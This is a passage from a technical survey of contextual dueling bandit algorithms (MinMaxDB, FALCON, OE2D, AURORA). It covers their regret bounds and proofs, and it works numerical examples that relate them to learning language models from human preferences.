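Suppose the learner plays rock and scissors, and the opponent replies after seeing both actions. The opponent picks rock, which ties with rock and beats scissors, for an average advantage of 1/2. Every other pair loses at least as much, so regret measured this way would grow linearly for any learner. If the learner instead plays all three actions with equal probability, and the opponent sees only the probabilities, every reply wins as often as it loses and the regret is zero. The learner must therefore randomise, and regret must be measured using the learner's probabilities, before the actions are drawn.

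Even when one action beats all the others, the opponent's best reply to a mixture of actions may be a different action. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, the highest-reward action is always a best reply, so best-response regret is that action's average advantage over the learner's choices.

Dudík and colleagues use a weaker benchmark, in which the opponent must choose one policy from $\Pi$ and keep it for all $T$ rounds. A bound on best-response regret implies a bound on regret against this benchmark, with an extra term of order $\sqrt{T\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}$. Without realizability, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear best-response regret. A later section covers what Saha and Krishnamurthy say about that case.

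### From predictions to a distribution

At the start of a round, the learner sees the context and asks the oracle for a prediction about each of the $K(K-1)/2$ pairs of actions. Skew symmetry supplies the other half of the predicted matrix $\hat Y_t$. The learner then looks for a distribution $p_t$ that satisfies one constraint for every action $i$:

$$\sum_{b} \hat Y_t[i,b]\, p_t[b] + \frac{2}{\gamma\, p_t[i]} \;\le\; \frac{5K}{\gamma}.$$

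It draws two actions independently from $p_t$, observes the duel, and gives the pair and its outcome (1 or −1) to the oracle as a new training example.

The sum in the constraint is the predicted advantage of action $i$ over the learner's own distribution. The term $2/(\gamma p_t[i])$ is large for actions that the learner rarely plays, and prevents it from abandoning any of them. The parameter $\gamma$ sets how much the learner relies on the predictions. If $g_i$ is the predicted advantage of the learner's distribution over action $i$, the constraint becomes

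$$p_t[i] \;\ge\; \frac{2}{5K + \gamma\, g_i}.$$

The learner plays an action less often if it expects the action to lose by more. Since $g_i$ is at most 1, the learner plays every action with probability at least $2/(5K+\gamma)$.

Take two actions, A and B, with a predicted advantage of 0.4 for A, and let $\gamma = 200$. Then $5K/\gamma = 0.05$. If $p$ is the probability of playing B, the constraints for A and B are

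$$0.4\,p + \frac{0.01}{1-p} \le 0.05, \qquad -0.4\,(1-p) + \frac{0.01}{p} \le 0.05.$$

The constraint for A requires $p$ to be at most about 0.097, because otherwise A would have too large an advantage over the learner's mixture. The constraint for B requires $p$ to be at least about 0.023, so that the learner keeps checking B. Uniform play violates the constraint for A, because it makes the left side equal to 0.22.

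At $\gamma = 20$ the limit rises to 0.5, and the left side for A under uniform play is 0.4, so uniform play is allowed. Under the formula given below, $\gamma$ grows with the square root of $T$, so it is small in short runs, where the learner has little time to benefit from its predictions.

With $p = 0.05$, which satisfies both constraints at $\gamma = 200$, the learner compares A with B in only 9.5% of rounds. In nearly all other rounds it compares A with itself. Those duels provide no information, but they add no regret if A really is better. If the prediction is right, the regret is 0.02 per round.

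The same mechanism replaces optimism in the earlier example with responses A, B and C. If the oracle predicts with $f_1$, the advantage of A over C is 0.76. With $\gamma = 200$, the learner still plays C at least 1.2% of the time, so it compares C with another response about once every 42 rounds. At this minimum rate, the roughly ten duels needed to identify $f_2$ would take about 420 rounds. PbOP tries C immediately, but it must search the confidence set to learn that C is worth trying.

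### Deriving the regret bound

The proof starts with an inequality that holds in every round, whatever the true preferences are:

$$\max_q\; q^\top f^* p \;\le\; \frac{5K}{\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{4}\, \mathbb{E}_{a,b\sim p}\Big[\big(\hat Y[a,b] - f^*[a,b]\big)^2\Big].$$

The expected squared error is over pairs that the learner draws, so if the learner loses much more than $5K/\gamma$, the predictions must be wrong about duels it is likely to see. The oracle can learn from those duels.

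Saha and Krishnamurthy give a short proof directly from the constraints. The version here has slightly different constants, chosen to match their main theorem. Fix the opponent's distribution $q$, and let $e_a = \sum_b (f^*[a,b]-\hat Y[a,b])\,p[b]$ be the error in the predicted advantage of action $a$ over the learner's mixture. Averaging the $K$ constraints with weights $q$ gives

$$q^\top f^* p = q^\top \hat Y p + \sum_a q_a e_a \;\le\; \frac{5K}{\gamma} - \frac{2}{\gamma}\sum_a \frac{q_a}{p_a} + \sum_a q_a e_a.$$

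For any numbers $u$ and $v$, $uv \le u^2/\gamma + \gamma v^2/4$. With $u = q_a/\sqrt{p_a}$ and $v = \sqrt{p_a}\,e_a$, this becomes

$$q_a e_a \;\le\; \frac{q_a^2}{\gamma\, p_a} + \frac{\gamma}{4}\, p_a e_a^2.$$

Because $q_a^2 \le q_a$, the negative term $-2q_a/(\gamma p_a)$ more than cancels $q_a^2/(\gamma p_a)$. This leaves $5K/\gamma$ plus $\tfrac{\gamma}{4}\sum_a p_a e_a^2$. Each $e_a$ is an average over $b$, and the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so this sum is at most the expected squared error in the inequality.

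The argument assumes that some distribution satisfies all $K$ constraints. Saha and Krishnamurthy prove this in their Lemma 3, which considers the worst case of a single round:

$$V(\gamma) = \max_{\hat Y}\, \min_{p}\, \max_{f^*,\,q} \Big( \text{best-response regret of } p - \frac{\gamma}{4} \times \text{expected squared error of } \hat Y \Big).$$

The lemma says that $V(\gamma) \le 5K/\gamma$ whenever $\gamma \ge 2K$. To prove it, they first find the true matrix that is worst for the learner. An error in the predictions can increase the regret linearly, but the penalty for it is quadratic, so there is a worst error for each pair. Substituting these errors leaves an upper bound on what the opponent can gain:

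$$q^\top \hat Y p + \frac{2}{\gamma} \sum_a \frac{q_a}{p_a}.$$

This expression is linear in $q$ and convex in $p$, so by the minimax theorem we can suppose that the opponent reveals $q$ first. The learner can then copy $q$, mixed with a small share $\varepsilon = K/\gamma$ of uniform play so that no probability is zero. An exact copy would have no disadvantage, because $q^\top \hat Y q = 0$ for a skew-symmetric matrix, and the uniform share introduces a disadvantage of at most $K/\gamma$. The sum of ratios is at most $2K$ if $\varepsilon \le 1/2$, which adds $4K/\gamma$ and brings the total to $5K/\gamma$.

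The learner doesn't actually know $q$, but the minimax theorem guarantees that some $p$ stays within this limit against every $q$. Since the expression is linear in $q$, only the $K$ single actions need to be checked, which gives the $K$ constraints. The problem is convex and has $K$ variables, so standard methods solve it in polynomial time. An approximate solution only changes the constant in the bound.

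Finally, one adds the inequality over all $T$ rounds. Under realizability, the total squared error on the pairs actually played is at most $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$ on average over the randomness, so

$$R_T^{\mathrm{BR}} \;\le\; \frac{5KT}{\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{4}\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T).$$

Setting $\gamma = \sqrt{20KT/\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)}$ makes the two terms equal and gives

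$$R_T^{\mathrm{BR}} \;\le\; \sqrt{5KT\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)},$$

which Saha and Krishnamurthy state for $T \ge 4K\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$.

This bound does not include the eluder dimension, because the proof treats each round separately and depends on the class only through the oracle's error. The true preferences could even drift over time, as long as the oracle's total squared error stays small.

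### What comes from SquareCB

MinMaxDB adapts SquareCB, the algorithm that Foster and Rakhlin designed for ordinary contextual bandits. There the oracle predicts one score per action. SquareCB finds the action with the best score and gives every other action the probability

$$p_a = \frac{1}{K + \gamma \cdot \text{gap}_a},$$

where the gap is the difference between its score and the best one. The best-looking action gets the remaining probability. With two actions, a gap of 0.4 and $\gamma = 200$, the weaker one gets 1.2%. Foster and Rakhlin took this rule from a 1999 paper by Abe and Long on linear bandits and showed that it works with any online regression oracle. Their proof also bounds the regret in each round by the squared prediction error plus a small constant, in their case $2K/\gamma$.

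MinMaxDB's lower bound on $p_t[i]$ has nearly the same form, but duels have no fixed score from which to measure a gap. An action's estimated quality depends on its opponent, which here is drawn from the learner's own distribution. The probabilities therefore appear on both sides of the inequality, and the learner must solve for them together. A rule that starts by picking the best action would fail in rock-paper-scissors, where no action is best. Skew symmetry makes the problem solvable because it ensures that a player who uses the same distribution as the opponent breaks even on average.

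### Rates for particular classes

A bound for a specific class follows from any online regression method whose error is known. Saha and Krishnamurthy list several, including these three, shown without constants:

| Class and regression method | $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$ | Best-response regret | Work per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite class, exponential weights | $\log\lvert\mathcal{F}\rvert$ | $\sqrt{KT\log\lvert\mathcal{F}\rvert}$ | proportional to $\lvert\mathcal{F}\rvert$ |
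| Linear in $d$ features, Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster | $d\log(T/d)$ | $\sqrt{dKT\log(T/d)}$ | polynomial in $d$ |
| Linear, online gradient descent | $\sqrt{T}$ | $K^{1/2}\,T^{3/4}$ | proportional to $d$ |

The Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster is a form of regularised least squares. When MinMaxDB uses this forecaster as its oracle, it runs in polynomial time without further assumptions about the oracle.

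Online gradient descent takes one small step after each example. Its error bound does not depend on the number of features, but the regret grows as $T^{3/4}$, so halving the average regret takes 16 times as many rounds. Foster and Rakhlin note that this rate is already optimal in ordinary contextual bandits when the number of features is large.

If preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model with linear rewards, the logistic curve makes the regression problem nonlinear. A second-order method for such models gives regret of order $\sqrt{dKT\log T}$ divided by the smallest slope of the curve. This bound is also weak because the curve is nearly flat at its ends.

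The optimal rate for finite classes comes from exponential weights, a method that keeps a weight for every function in the class, shrinks it exponentially as the function's squared error grows, and predicts with the weighted average. For the class of $2^{100}$ networks, with ten actions and a million rounds, the bound is about 83,000, or 0.083 per round, so the opponent would win only about 54% of duels on average. But nobody could compute the predictions, since each one is an average over all $2^{100}$ networks.

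For neural networks with suitably bounded weights, Foster and Rakhlin prove that $T^{3/4}$ is the optimal rate in ordinary contextual bandits and that SquareCB can achieve it. The oracle in their proof uses a method similar to exponential weights on a finite list of functions that covers the class to within $\varepsilon$. For these networks, the length of the list grows like $\exp(1/\varepsilon^2)$, which is about $10^{43}$ functions at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants.

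In practice, one would train a network by gradient descent and use its predictions. MinMaxDB would still run, since it needs only a matrix of numbers, but $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$ would be unknown, so $\gamma$ would have to be tuned. Saha and Krishnamurthy report no experiments, but they cite evidence from ordinary contextual bandits that regression-based algorithms may work better in practice than classification-based ones.

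### The cost of many actions

MinMaxDB explores by giving every action some probability, so it scales poorly with the number of actions $K$. Its regret bound grows with $\sqrt{K}$, and each round requires making $K(K-1)/2$ predictions and solving a convex problem in $K$ variables. Regret cannot exceed $T$, so the bound is informative only once $T$ exceeds $5K\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$. For ten actions and the class of $2^{100}$ networks, this takes about 7,000 rounds.

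With no context and no structure, the class must contain every possible preference matrix, so the logarithm of its size is of order $K^2$. The regret is then of order $\sqrt{K^3T}$, which is $K$ times that of the best known algorithm for this case.

Foster and Rakhlin explain why a general method can't avoid the factor $\sqrt{K}$ in ordinary bandits. If the actions have nothing in common, an oracle can achieve a squared-error regret of only $\log K$, but every bandit algorithm has worst-case regret of order at least $\sqrt{KT}$. They cite a computational lower bound suggesting that an efficient reduction of this kind can't depend on $\log K$ alone.

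For linear classes, Saha and Krishnamurthy describe a different algorithm with regret of order $d\log(KT)\sqrt{T}$. It adds a confidence width to every entry of the predicted matrix and then solves a linear feasibility problem to choose a joint distribution over pairs. The regret grows only logarithmically with $K$, but the learner still has to compute all $K^2$ entries. The confidence widths are easy to compute for linear functions but not for neural networks.

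If the actions are all of the roughly $10^{470}$ possible 100-token responses, the learner can't fill in the matrix, and the regret bound is useless for any realistic number of rounds. Later sections cover continuous actions and methods that sample from a policy without listing all the actions.

One could also sample eight responses to each prompt and run MinMaxDB on those alone, which would take only 28 predictions per prompt. But the regret bound would then compare the learner's choices only with other choices from the same eight responses. If all eight were bad, the learner could have zero regret and still give a bad answer.

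## Replacing the online oracle with batch regression

MinMaxDB needs new predictions in every round, from an oracle whose guarantee holds for any sequence of duels. People who train models usually take the simpler approach of collecting a dataset, fitting a function to it and using that function for a while. Simchi-Levi and Xu proved that this is enough for optimal regret in ordinary contextual bandits, and their algorithm, FALCON, needs only about 20 fits in a million rounds. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Saha and Schapire, 2025) extends the approach to duels.

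### Why an online oracle is harder to build

Suppose there are a million possible inputs. One function in the class is 0 everywhere, and each of the million others is 1 on a single input and 0 on the rest. The true function is the one that is always 0.

A learner who refits by least squares after every example may choose any function that agrees with the data so far. An adversary who can see the current fit presents the one input where it equals 1. The prediction is wrong, so the learner switches to another function that fits the data, and the adversary repeats this. With unlucky tie-breaking, this can continue for a million rounds. Exponential weights avoids this by averaging over all the functions, which keeps every prediction close to 0. Its total squared error is at most of order $\log|\mathcal{F}|$, which is about 14 here, but it has to maintain a million and one weights.

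If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, least squares works well on the same class. An input that hasn't appeared in the first $n$ draws is probably rare, so a wrong fit there will seldom matter.

Efficient online methods exist for some classes, and Saha and Krishnamurthy note that these include infinite-dimensional linear classes. Simchi-Levi and Xu know of no efficient online method for general classes, and they cite Hazan and Koren's result that no generic procedure can turn an offline method into one that handles fully adversarial sequences. Statistical learning theory provides offline error bounds for many more classes, and Qin and Zhang add that offline oracles are simpler to implement.

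### One fit per epoch

FALCON is for ordinary contextual bandits with rewards between 0 and 1. It had been an open problem since 2012 whether a tractable algorithm could achieve optimal regret in this setting for a general class.

The algorithm divides the run into epochs that end at rounds $\tau_1 < \tau_2 < \dots$, for example at $\tau_m = 2^m$. At the start of epoch $m$, it makes a single least-squares fit $\hat f_m$ to all the data so far and sets

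$$\gamma_m = c\,\sqrt{\frac{K\,\tau_{m-1}}{\log\big(|\mathcal{F}|\,\log(\tau_{m-1})\,m/\delta\big)}}.$$

Both stay fixed until the epoch ends. In each round, FALCON picks an action by SquareCB's rule, also called inverse-gap weighting. Every action except the one with the highest predicted reward gets the probability

$$p_m(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{K + \gamma_m \cdot \text{gap}_m(x,a)},$$

with the gap now measured under $\hat f_m$. Unlike in SquareCB, $\gamma$ grows from epoch to epoch, so the learner explores less as its data accumulate.

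With doubling epochs, FALCON's regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\log(|\mathcal{F}|\log T/\delta)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, which nearly matches the known lower bound. For ten actions, a million rounds and the class of $2^{100}$ networks, FALCON makes 20 oracle calls. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, ILOVETOCONBANDITS would make about 380 calls to its much harder classification oracle, and RegCB up to a billion calls to a least-squares oracle. SquareCB would make about a million calls to an online oracle.

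If $T$ is known in advance, even fewer fits are enough. The regret in an epoch is roughly its length times $\sqrt{K\log|\mathcal{F}|/\tau_{m-1}}$, because the fit uses the first $\tau_{m-1}$ rounds. Simchi-Levi and Xu give the schedule $\tau_m = \lfloor 2T^{1-2^{-m}} \rfloor$, for which

$$\frac{\tau_m}{\sqrt{\tau_{m-1}}} \approx \sqrt{2T}.$$

Every epoch after the first therefore adds about the same amount of regret, and there are about $\log\log T$ epochs. When $T$ is one million, the first four epochs end at about rounds 2,000, 63,000, 356,000 and 843,000, and the fifth runs to the end.

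The theorem's constants are conservative. With $c = 1/30$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\gamma_m$ is only about 9 in the last of the 20 doubling epochs. The learner would still play an action whose fitted value is a full point below the best in about 5% of rounds, compared with 10% under uniform play. A practical run would need a larger $c$ than the theorem allows.

### How one epoch's data control the next fit

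An offline oracle can have a small average error but a large error on an action that the learner rarely plays. Inverse-gap weighting limits the size of that error. This is easiest to see when each fit uses only the data from the previous epoch, as in Qin and Zhang's algorithm.

Within an epoch, the rule for choosing actions doesn't change. If the contexts are independent, the epoch's examples are therefore independent draws from one distribution, as the offline oracle requires. The oracle then guarantees that

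$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p_{m-1}}\big[(\hat f_m(x,a) - f^*(x,a))^2\big] \le \varepsilon_m.$$

Take any policy $\pi$ that assigns one action to each context. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the error in its predicted average reward satisfies

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f_m(x,\pi(x)) - f^*(x,\pi(x))\big]\Big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\varepsilon_m \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{p_{m-1}(\pi(x)\mid x)}\right]}.$$

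The expectation on the right is large if the learner rarely played the actions that $\pi$ recommends. But $1/p_{m-1}(a \mid x)$ is at most $K + \gamma_{m-1}\cdot\text{gap}_{m-1}(x,a)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{p_{m-1}(\pi(x)\mid x)}\right] \le K + \gamma_{m-1}\,\widehat{\mathrm{Reg}}_{m-1}(\pi),$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{Reg}}_{m-1}(\pi)$ is the average gap of $\pi$ under the previous fit. The new fit is therefore accurate for every policy that looked good under the old one. It can be less accurate for a policy that looked bad, but only to a degree that depends on how bad the policy looked.

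The proof is by induction over epochs. Because $\gamma_m$ is proportional to $\sqrt{K/\varepsilon_m}$, the error for a policy is at most a small fraction of its previously predicted regret plus a multiple of $K/\gamma_m$. This keeps true and predicted regret within about a factor of two of each other, up to another multiple of $K/\gamma_m$. The learner's predicted regret is below $K/\gamma_m$, since each action contributes at most $1/\gamma_m$ to it.

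For example, suppose there are ten actions and $\gamma = 200$. The current fit rates B highest and rates C 0.3 lower in every context, although C is really 0.2 better than B. The learner still plays C in one round out of 70. If the next fit has a mean squared error of 0.0001 on this data, its error on C is at most $\sqrt{70 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.08$ on average. B gets at least a tenth of the rounds, so the average error on B is at most about 0.03. Together these errors are smaller than the true gap of 0.2, so the new fit must rate C above B on average.

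SquareCB relies on its online oracle to handle the dependence between rounds. With batch regression, exploration in one epoch has to make the estimates accurate enough for the next. The guarantee holds on average over contexts, and Simchi-Levi and Xu point out that an offline oracle for a general class can't provide useful error bounds for each context separately.

| | Online regression oracle | Offline regression oracle |
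|---|---|---|
| Data covered by the guarantee | any sequence, even an adversarial one | independent draws from one distribution |
| What the guarantee limits | total error along the sequence | average error on that distribution |
| Standard method for a finite class | exponential weights | least squares |
| Updates in a million rounds | one million | 20 with doubling epochs |
| Contexts in the bandit theorem | arbitrary | independent, from a fixed distribution |

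The offline oracle can still require a lot of computation. Least squares over $2^{100}$ networks is a search over the whole class unless the class has structure that a solver can use. FALCON removes only the need for a harder search than this.

### From rewards to duels

The simplest way to apply FALCON to comparisons is to draw the second action from a fixed rule, such as the reference policy, and count a win for the first action as a reward of 1 and a loss as 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the action with the highest reward also has the highest win rate against any such rule, so FALCON would learn to choose it.

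However, the second action counts towards regret too. If the reference policy's responses are on average 1 unit worse than the best one, they add 0.5 to the regret in every round, no matter how well the learner chooses the first action. When preferences are cyclic, the best reply to the reference policy may also lose badly to another response.

To keep best-response regret small, the learner must draw both actions from distributions that improve over time, which makes the batch argument harder. An action's advantage in a duel depends on its opponent, whereas its reward in FALCON doesn't depend on what else the learner plays, and the learner's distribution over opponents changes every epoch. Suppose the learner played rock 96% of the time in the last epoch, and paper and scissors 2% each. It would have seen paper and scissors often enough individually, but against each other in only about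 one duel in 1,250. If the next distribution gives paper a large share, the learner needs to know how scissors does against it. A Bradley-Terry learner could infer this from how each did against rock, but with general preferences the learner has to observe duels between paper and scissors.

Saha and Schapire describe their algorithm as a regularised min-max optimisation. MinMaxDB already solves a similar problem, but the important difference is that the new algorithm gets its predictions from an offline oracle.

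For a finite set of $K$ actions, one version of Saha and Schapire's abstract gives best-response regret of order $K\sqrt{T}$ for general preferences, up to logarithmic factors. MinMaxDB's bound grows with $\sqrt{K}$ instead of $K$, which makes it better by a factor of about 3.2 for ten actions. Replacing the $K$ actions in FALCON's bound with the $K^2$ ordered pairs that a learner has to cover would also give $K\sqrt{T}$. The abstract published at NeurIPS 2025 omits this rate and presents the result for continuous action spaces as the main contribution.

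That result gives regret of order $\sqrt{dT}$, up to logarithmic factors. With infinitely many actions, the learner needs some structure that connects them. According to *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (2026), Saha and Schapire's continuous model assumes objectives that are linear in the actions, with stochastic feedback. The values of a linear function at $d$ linearly independent actions determine it everywhere, so the learner doesn't have to try every action.

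The same 2026 paper traces dueling with continuous actions to Yue and Joachims, whose Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent (2009) has regret of order $T^{3/4}$ for a fixed concave utility. Saha and Schapire claim the first $\sqrt{dT}$ guarantee for the contextual problem.

In their conference slides, Saha and Schapire label both the finite and the continuous results "for special classes!" The rates therefore do not show that batch regression is enough for duels with an arbitrary class, whereas FALCON's theorem does show this for numerical rewards. Saha and Schapire also report that their method had significantly lower regret than existing baselines in experiments.

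### Large action sets with numerical rewards

Qin and Zhang's Offline Estimation to Decisions (OE2D) framework generalises FALCON. Its theorems cover only numerical rewards, not duels, but it is relevant here because it replaces the dependence on $K$ with a more general measure of how hard exploration is.

OE2D also fits one function per epoch. For each context, it then chooses the distribution $p$ that solves

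$$\min_p \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\lambda}\big[\hat f_m(x,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[\hat f_m(x,a)\big] + \frac{1}{\gamma_m}\,\mathrm{Cov}(p,\lambda).$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the set of distributions that the learner wants to compete with, such as all single actions. The first two terms are the predicted regret of $p$ against $\lambda$. The last measures how little data from $p$ would reveal about $\lambda$:

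$$\mathrm{Cov}(p,\lambda) = \sup_{g,g'} \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\lambda}[g(a)-g'(a)]\big)^2}{\varepsilon + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[(g(a)-g'(a))^2\big]},$$

where $g$ and $g'$ are members of the class restricted to the current context. It is large when two functions nearly agree on everything $p$ is likely to play and still disagree about $\lambda$.

If $\lambda$ is a single action $a$, this ratio is at most $1/p(a)$ for any class. If we replace the ratio with $1/p(a)$ and make the objective equal for all actions, we get $p(a) = 1/(\nu + \gamma_m\cdot\text{gap}_a)$, where $\nu$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is inverse-gap weighting with a slightly different normalisation.

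For larger action sets, the framework can use structure that $1/p(a)$ does not reflect. Qin and Zhang consider rewards that, for each context, are a known increasing function of a linear score in $d$ features. They also consider smoothed regret, which compares the learner with distributions whose density relative to a base distribution is at most $1/h$. If the base distribution is a language model's reference policy and $h = 0.01$, the benchmark is roughly the average reward of the best 1% of its responses. With an online oracle and a finite class, the known regret rates are of order $\sqrt{dT\log|\mathcal{F}|}$ for a linear reward and $\sqrt{T\log|\mathcal{F}|/h}$ for smoothed regret, and neither depends on the number of actions.

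OE2D is the first method to handle these two settings with only $O(\log T)$ offline oracle calls. An earlier general framework by Xu and Zeevi needed a call in every round. If $T$ is known, Qin and Zhang reduce the number of calls to $O(\log\log T)$, as FALCON does for small action sets.

However, some of the computation can remain hard even with few oracle calls. To evaluate $\mathrm{Cov}(p,\lambda)$ even once, the learner must maximise over pairs of functions, which Qin and Zhang describe as a nonconcave problem for general classes. This maximisation is similar to the search that makes PbOP's bonus intractable. Qin and Zhang avoid it by letting the learner use any upper bound on the ratio, and give tractable bounds for several examples. The bound $1/p(a)$ needs no search, but it brings back the dependence on the number of actions.

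### The requirement of a fixed context distribution

Batch methods can't handle arbitrary sequences of contexts. FALCON and OE2D assume that contexts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and their analyses rely on this assumption to carry accuracy from one epoch to the next. If the last epoch's prompts were 99% general conversation and 1% medicine, a fit could be poor on medical prompts and still have a small average error. If half of the next epoch's prompts are medical, that average is a poor guide to how well the learner will do. MinMaxDB's theorem allows this change, but its oracle must also predict well on the new prompts.

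Long epochs also delay correction. With the doubling schedule, a run of a million rounds makes its last fit after round 524,288 and uses it for the remaining 475,712 rounds. If the prompts change at round 600,000, the new data never affect the predictions. Fitting more often would help in practice, and FALCON's regret analysis allows it. But more frequent fitting doesn't restore the guarantee once the distribution has changed.

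The assumption is reasonable when a training run samples its prompts at random from a fixed pool. It is less plausible for a deployed system whose users change over time. It fails in a conversation where each message depends on the previous answer, because the learner's actions then influence the contexts. Qin and Zhang extend their analysis to some shifts in the context distribution, under additional assumptions.

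## Asking for a comparison only when the fitted models disagree

PbOP, MinMaxDB and FALCON all collect feedback in every round, even when past data already show which action is best. This is wasteful when the feedback comes from people. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries*, note that OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model tuned on human preferences, on only about 30,000 pieces of human feedback. Their algorithm, AURORA, combines MinMaxDB's online regression oracle with a confidence set and asks for a comparison only when models in the set differ on the best action. Using the confidence set requires the search that is intractable for PbOP, but for some classes repeated regression can perform this search.

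### One round of AURORA

Each function $f$ in the class gives a number between −1 and 1 for a context and a pair of actions, positive if the first action is better. A known increasing curve turns $f^*(x,a,b)$ into the probability that $a$ wins. If $f$ is a difference of rewards and the curve is logistic, this is the Bradley-Terry model. If $f$ is the advantage from MinMaxDB, the curve is $(1+f)/2$. Unlike MinMaxDB, AURORA doesn't allow cyclic preferences.

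At the start of a round, the learner forms the confidence set

$$\mathcal{F}_t = \Big\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \sum_{s<t} Z_s \big(f(x_s,a_s,b_s) - f_s(x_s,a_s,b_s)\big)^2 \le \beta \Big\},$$

where $Z_s$ is 1 if the learner asked for a comparison in round $s$ and 0 otherwise. PbOP measures distance from a single function that it refits to all the data. Here $f_s$ is the function that the oracle was using in round $s$. The oracle's guarantee limits the total squared error of those predictions, so a radius $\beta$ slightly larger than that limit keeps the true function in the set with high probability.

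The learner then lists the candidates $\mathcal{A}_t$, the actions that at least one function in the set ranks first. If there is only one candidate, it must be the best action, so the learner plays it in both positions and doesn't ask. If there are several, the learner asks for a comparison and computes the width

$$w_t = \max_{a,b \in \mathcal{A}_t}\; \max_{f,f' \in \mathcal{F}_t} \big( f(x_t,a,b) - f'(x_t,a,b) \big).$$

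The regret from playing any candidate is at most the width. For every candidate $a$, some function in the set ranks $a$ first and so gives the true best action no advantage over it. If the best action's true advantage over $a$ is 0.3, that function underestimates the advantage by at least 0.3.

The learner keeps a running estimate of its regret by adding up the widths of the rounds in which it asked for a comparison. While the total is below $\sqrt{KT/\beta}$, it draws both actions uniformly from the candidates. Above that, it switches to MinMaxDB's constraints, restricted to the candidates, with $\gamma = \sqrt{KT/\beta}$. The switch protects it against a known weakness of confidence sets. *Practical Contextual Bandits with Regression Oracles* (Foster, Agarwal and colleagues, 2018), which introduced RegCB, constructs a class of $N+1$ functions on which its confidence-set algorithms make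 about $N$ mistakes.

In the earlier example with three responses, $f_1$ ranks A first and $f_2$ ranks C first, so A and C are the candidates and the learner never plays B. The advantage of A over C is 0.76 under $f_1$ and −0.46 under $f_2$, which gives a width of 1.22. For a million rounds and $\delta = 0.05$, the radius $\beta$ is about 2,500. The learner switches rules after 29 queries, but equal play of A and C still satisfies the new constraints once the oracle predicts roughly like $f_2$. If the learner continues with equal play, half of its queries compare a response with itself and provide no information. It then needs about 3,300 queries to get the 1,700 duels between A and C that remove $f_1$, far more than the ten duels that would usually be enough. After that, the learner plays C for the remaining 99.7% of rounds without further queries.

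### Regret and number of queries

The gap $\Delta$ is the smallest advantage of the best action over any other action, across all contexts:

$$\Delta = \inf_x \min_{a \ne a^*(x)} f^*(x,a^*(x),a).$$

Let $d$ be the eluder dimension of the class at scale $\Delta$. With high probability, and up to logarithmic factors, the regret and the number of queries $Q_T$ satisfy

$$R_T \lesssim \min\Big\{ \sqrt{KT\beta},\; \frac{K^2\beta^2 d}{\Delta} \Big\}, \qquad Q_T \lesssim \min\Big\{ T,\; \frac{K^3\beta^3 d^2}{\Delta^2} \Big\}.$$

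If we ignore $K$ and $\beta$, the regret is of order $\min(\sqrt{T}, d/\Delta)$. When the gap $\Delta$ and the eluder dimension $d$ are fixed and $\beta$ grows only logarithmically with $T$, the regret and the number of queries also grow logarithmically with $T$.

Whenever two or more candidates remain, the width is at least the gap $\Delta$, because some function in the set ranks a wrong action first and so must be off by at least $\Delta$ on the duel between that action and the best one. The eluder dimension limits the number of queried duels with this much disagreement to about $\beta d/\Delta^2$. Uniform sampling picks the widest pair at least once in $K^2$ tries on average, so the learner asks for at most about $K^2\beta d/\Delta^2$ comparisons before only one candidate is left.

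The learner doesn't need to know $\Delta$, because the switching threshold, $\sqrt{KT/\beta}$, depends only on $K$, $T$ and $\beta$. On an easy problem, the sum of the widths never reaches the threshold, and the argument above applies to the whole run. If the sum does reach the threshold, then the threshold is at most about $K^2\beta d/\Delta$. The regret after the switch is of order $\sqrt{KT\beta}$, which is $\beta$ times the threshold, so it also satisfies the gap-dependent bound.

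The second case is much weaker for queries. The proof counts all $T$ rounds as queries and rearranges the inequality, which gives $K^3\beta^3d^2$. So in the three-response example, the theorem does not guarantee any saving in a million rounds, although a direct count gives about 3,300 queries.

Sekhari and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ makes a number of queries proportional to $T$ on some problem with gap $\sqrt{K/T}$. This lower bound shows that the dependence on $\Delta$ and $T$ in their upper bounds is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Their dependence on $K$ can probably be improved, since without contexts their gap-dependent regret is $K^2$ times the best known rate.

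A uniform gap is a strong assumption for language, where two responses to a prompt are often about equally good. A second theorem drops this assumption, but its query bound contains the term $T_\varepsilon^2\beta/K$, where $T_\varepsilon$ is the number of rounds in which the gap is at most $\varepsilon$. With three actions and $\beta = 2{,}500$, about 35 such near-ties in a million rounds make the bound useless, because this term then exceeds the number of rounds.

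### Outperforming the expert

Sekhari and colleagues extend AURORA to imitation learning, in which the learner acts for $H$ steps with guidance from an expert. The extension, AURORAE, runs one copy of AURORA for each step. When a copy needs a comparison, the expert judges which of two actions would lead to more reward if the expert took over afterwards. The learner then takes one of the two at random.

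Let $Q^e_h(x,a)$ be the future reward if the learner takes action $a$ at step $h$ and the expert continues, and let $V^e_h(x)$ be the future reward if the expert also chooses the action. The learner's total shortfall against the expert is at most $H$ times the earlier regret bound, minus

$$\mathrm{Adv}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}\Big[ \max_a Q^e_h(x_{t,h},a) - V^e_h(x_{t,h}) \Big].$$

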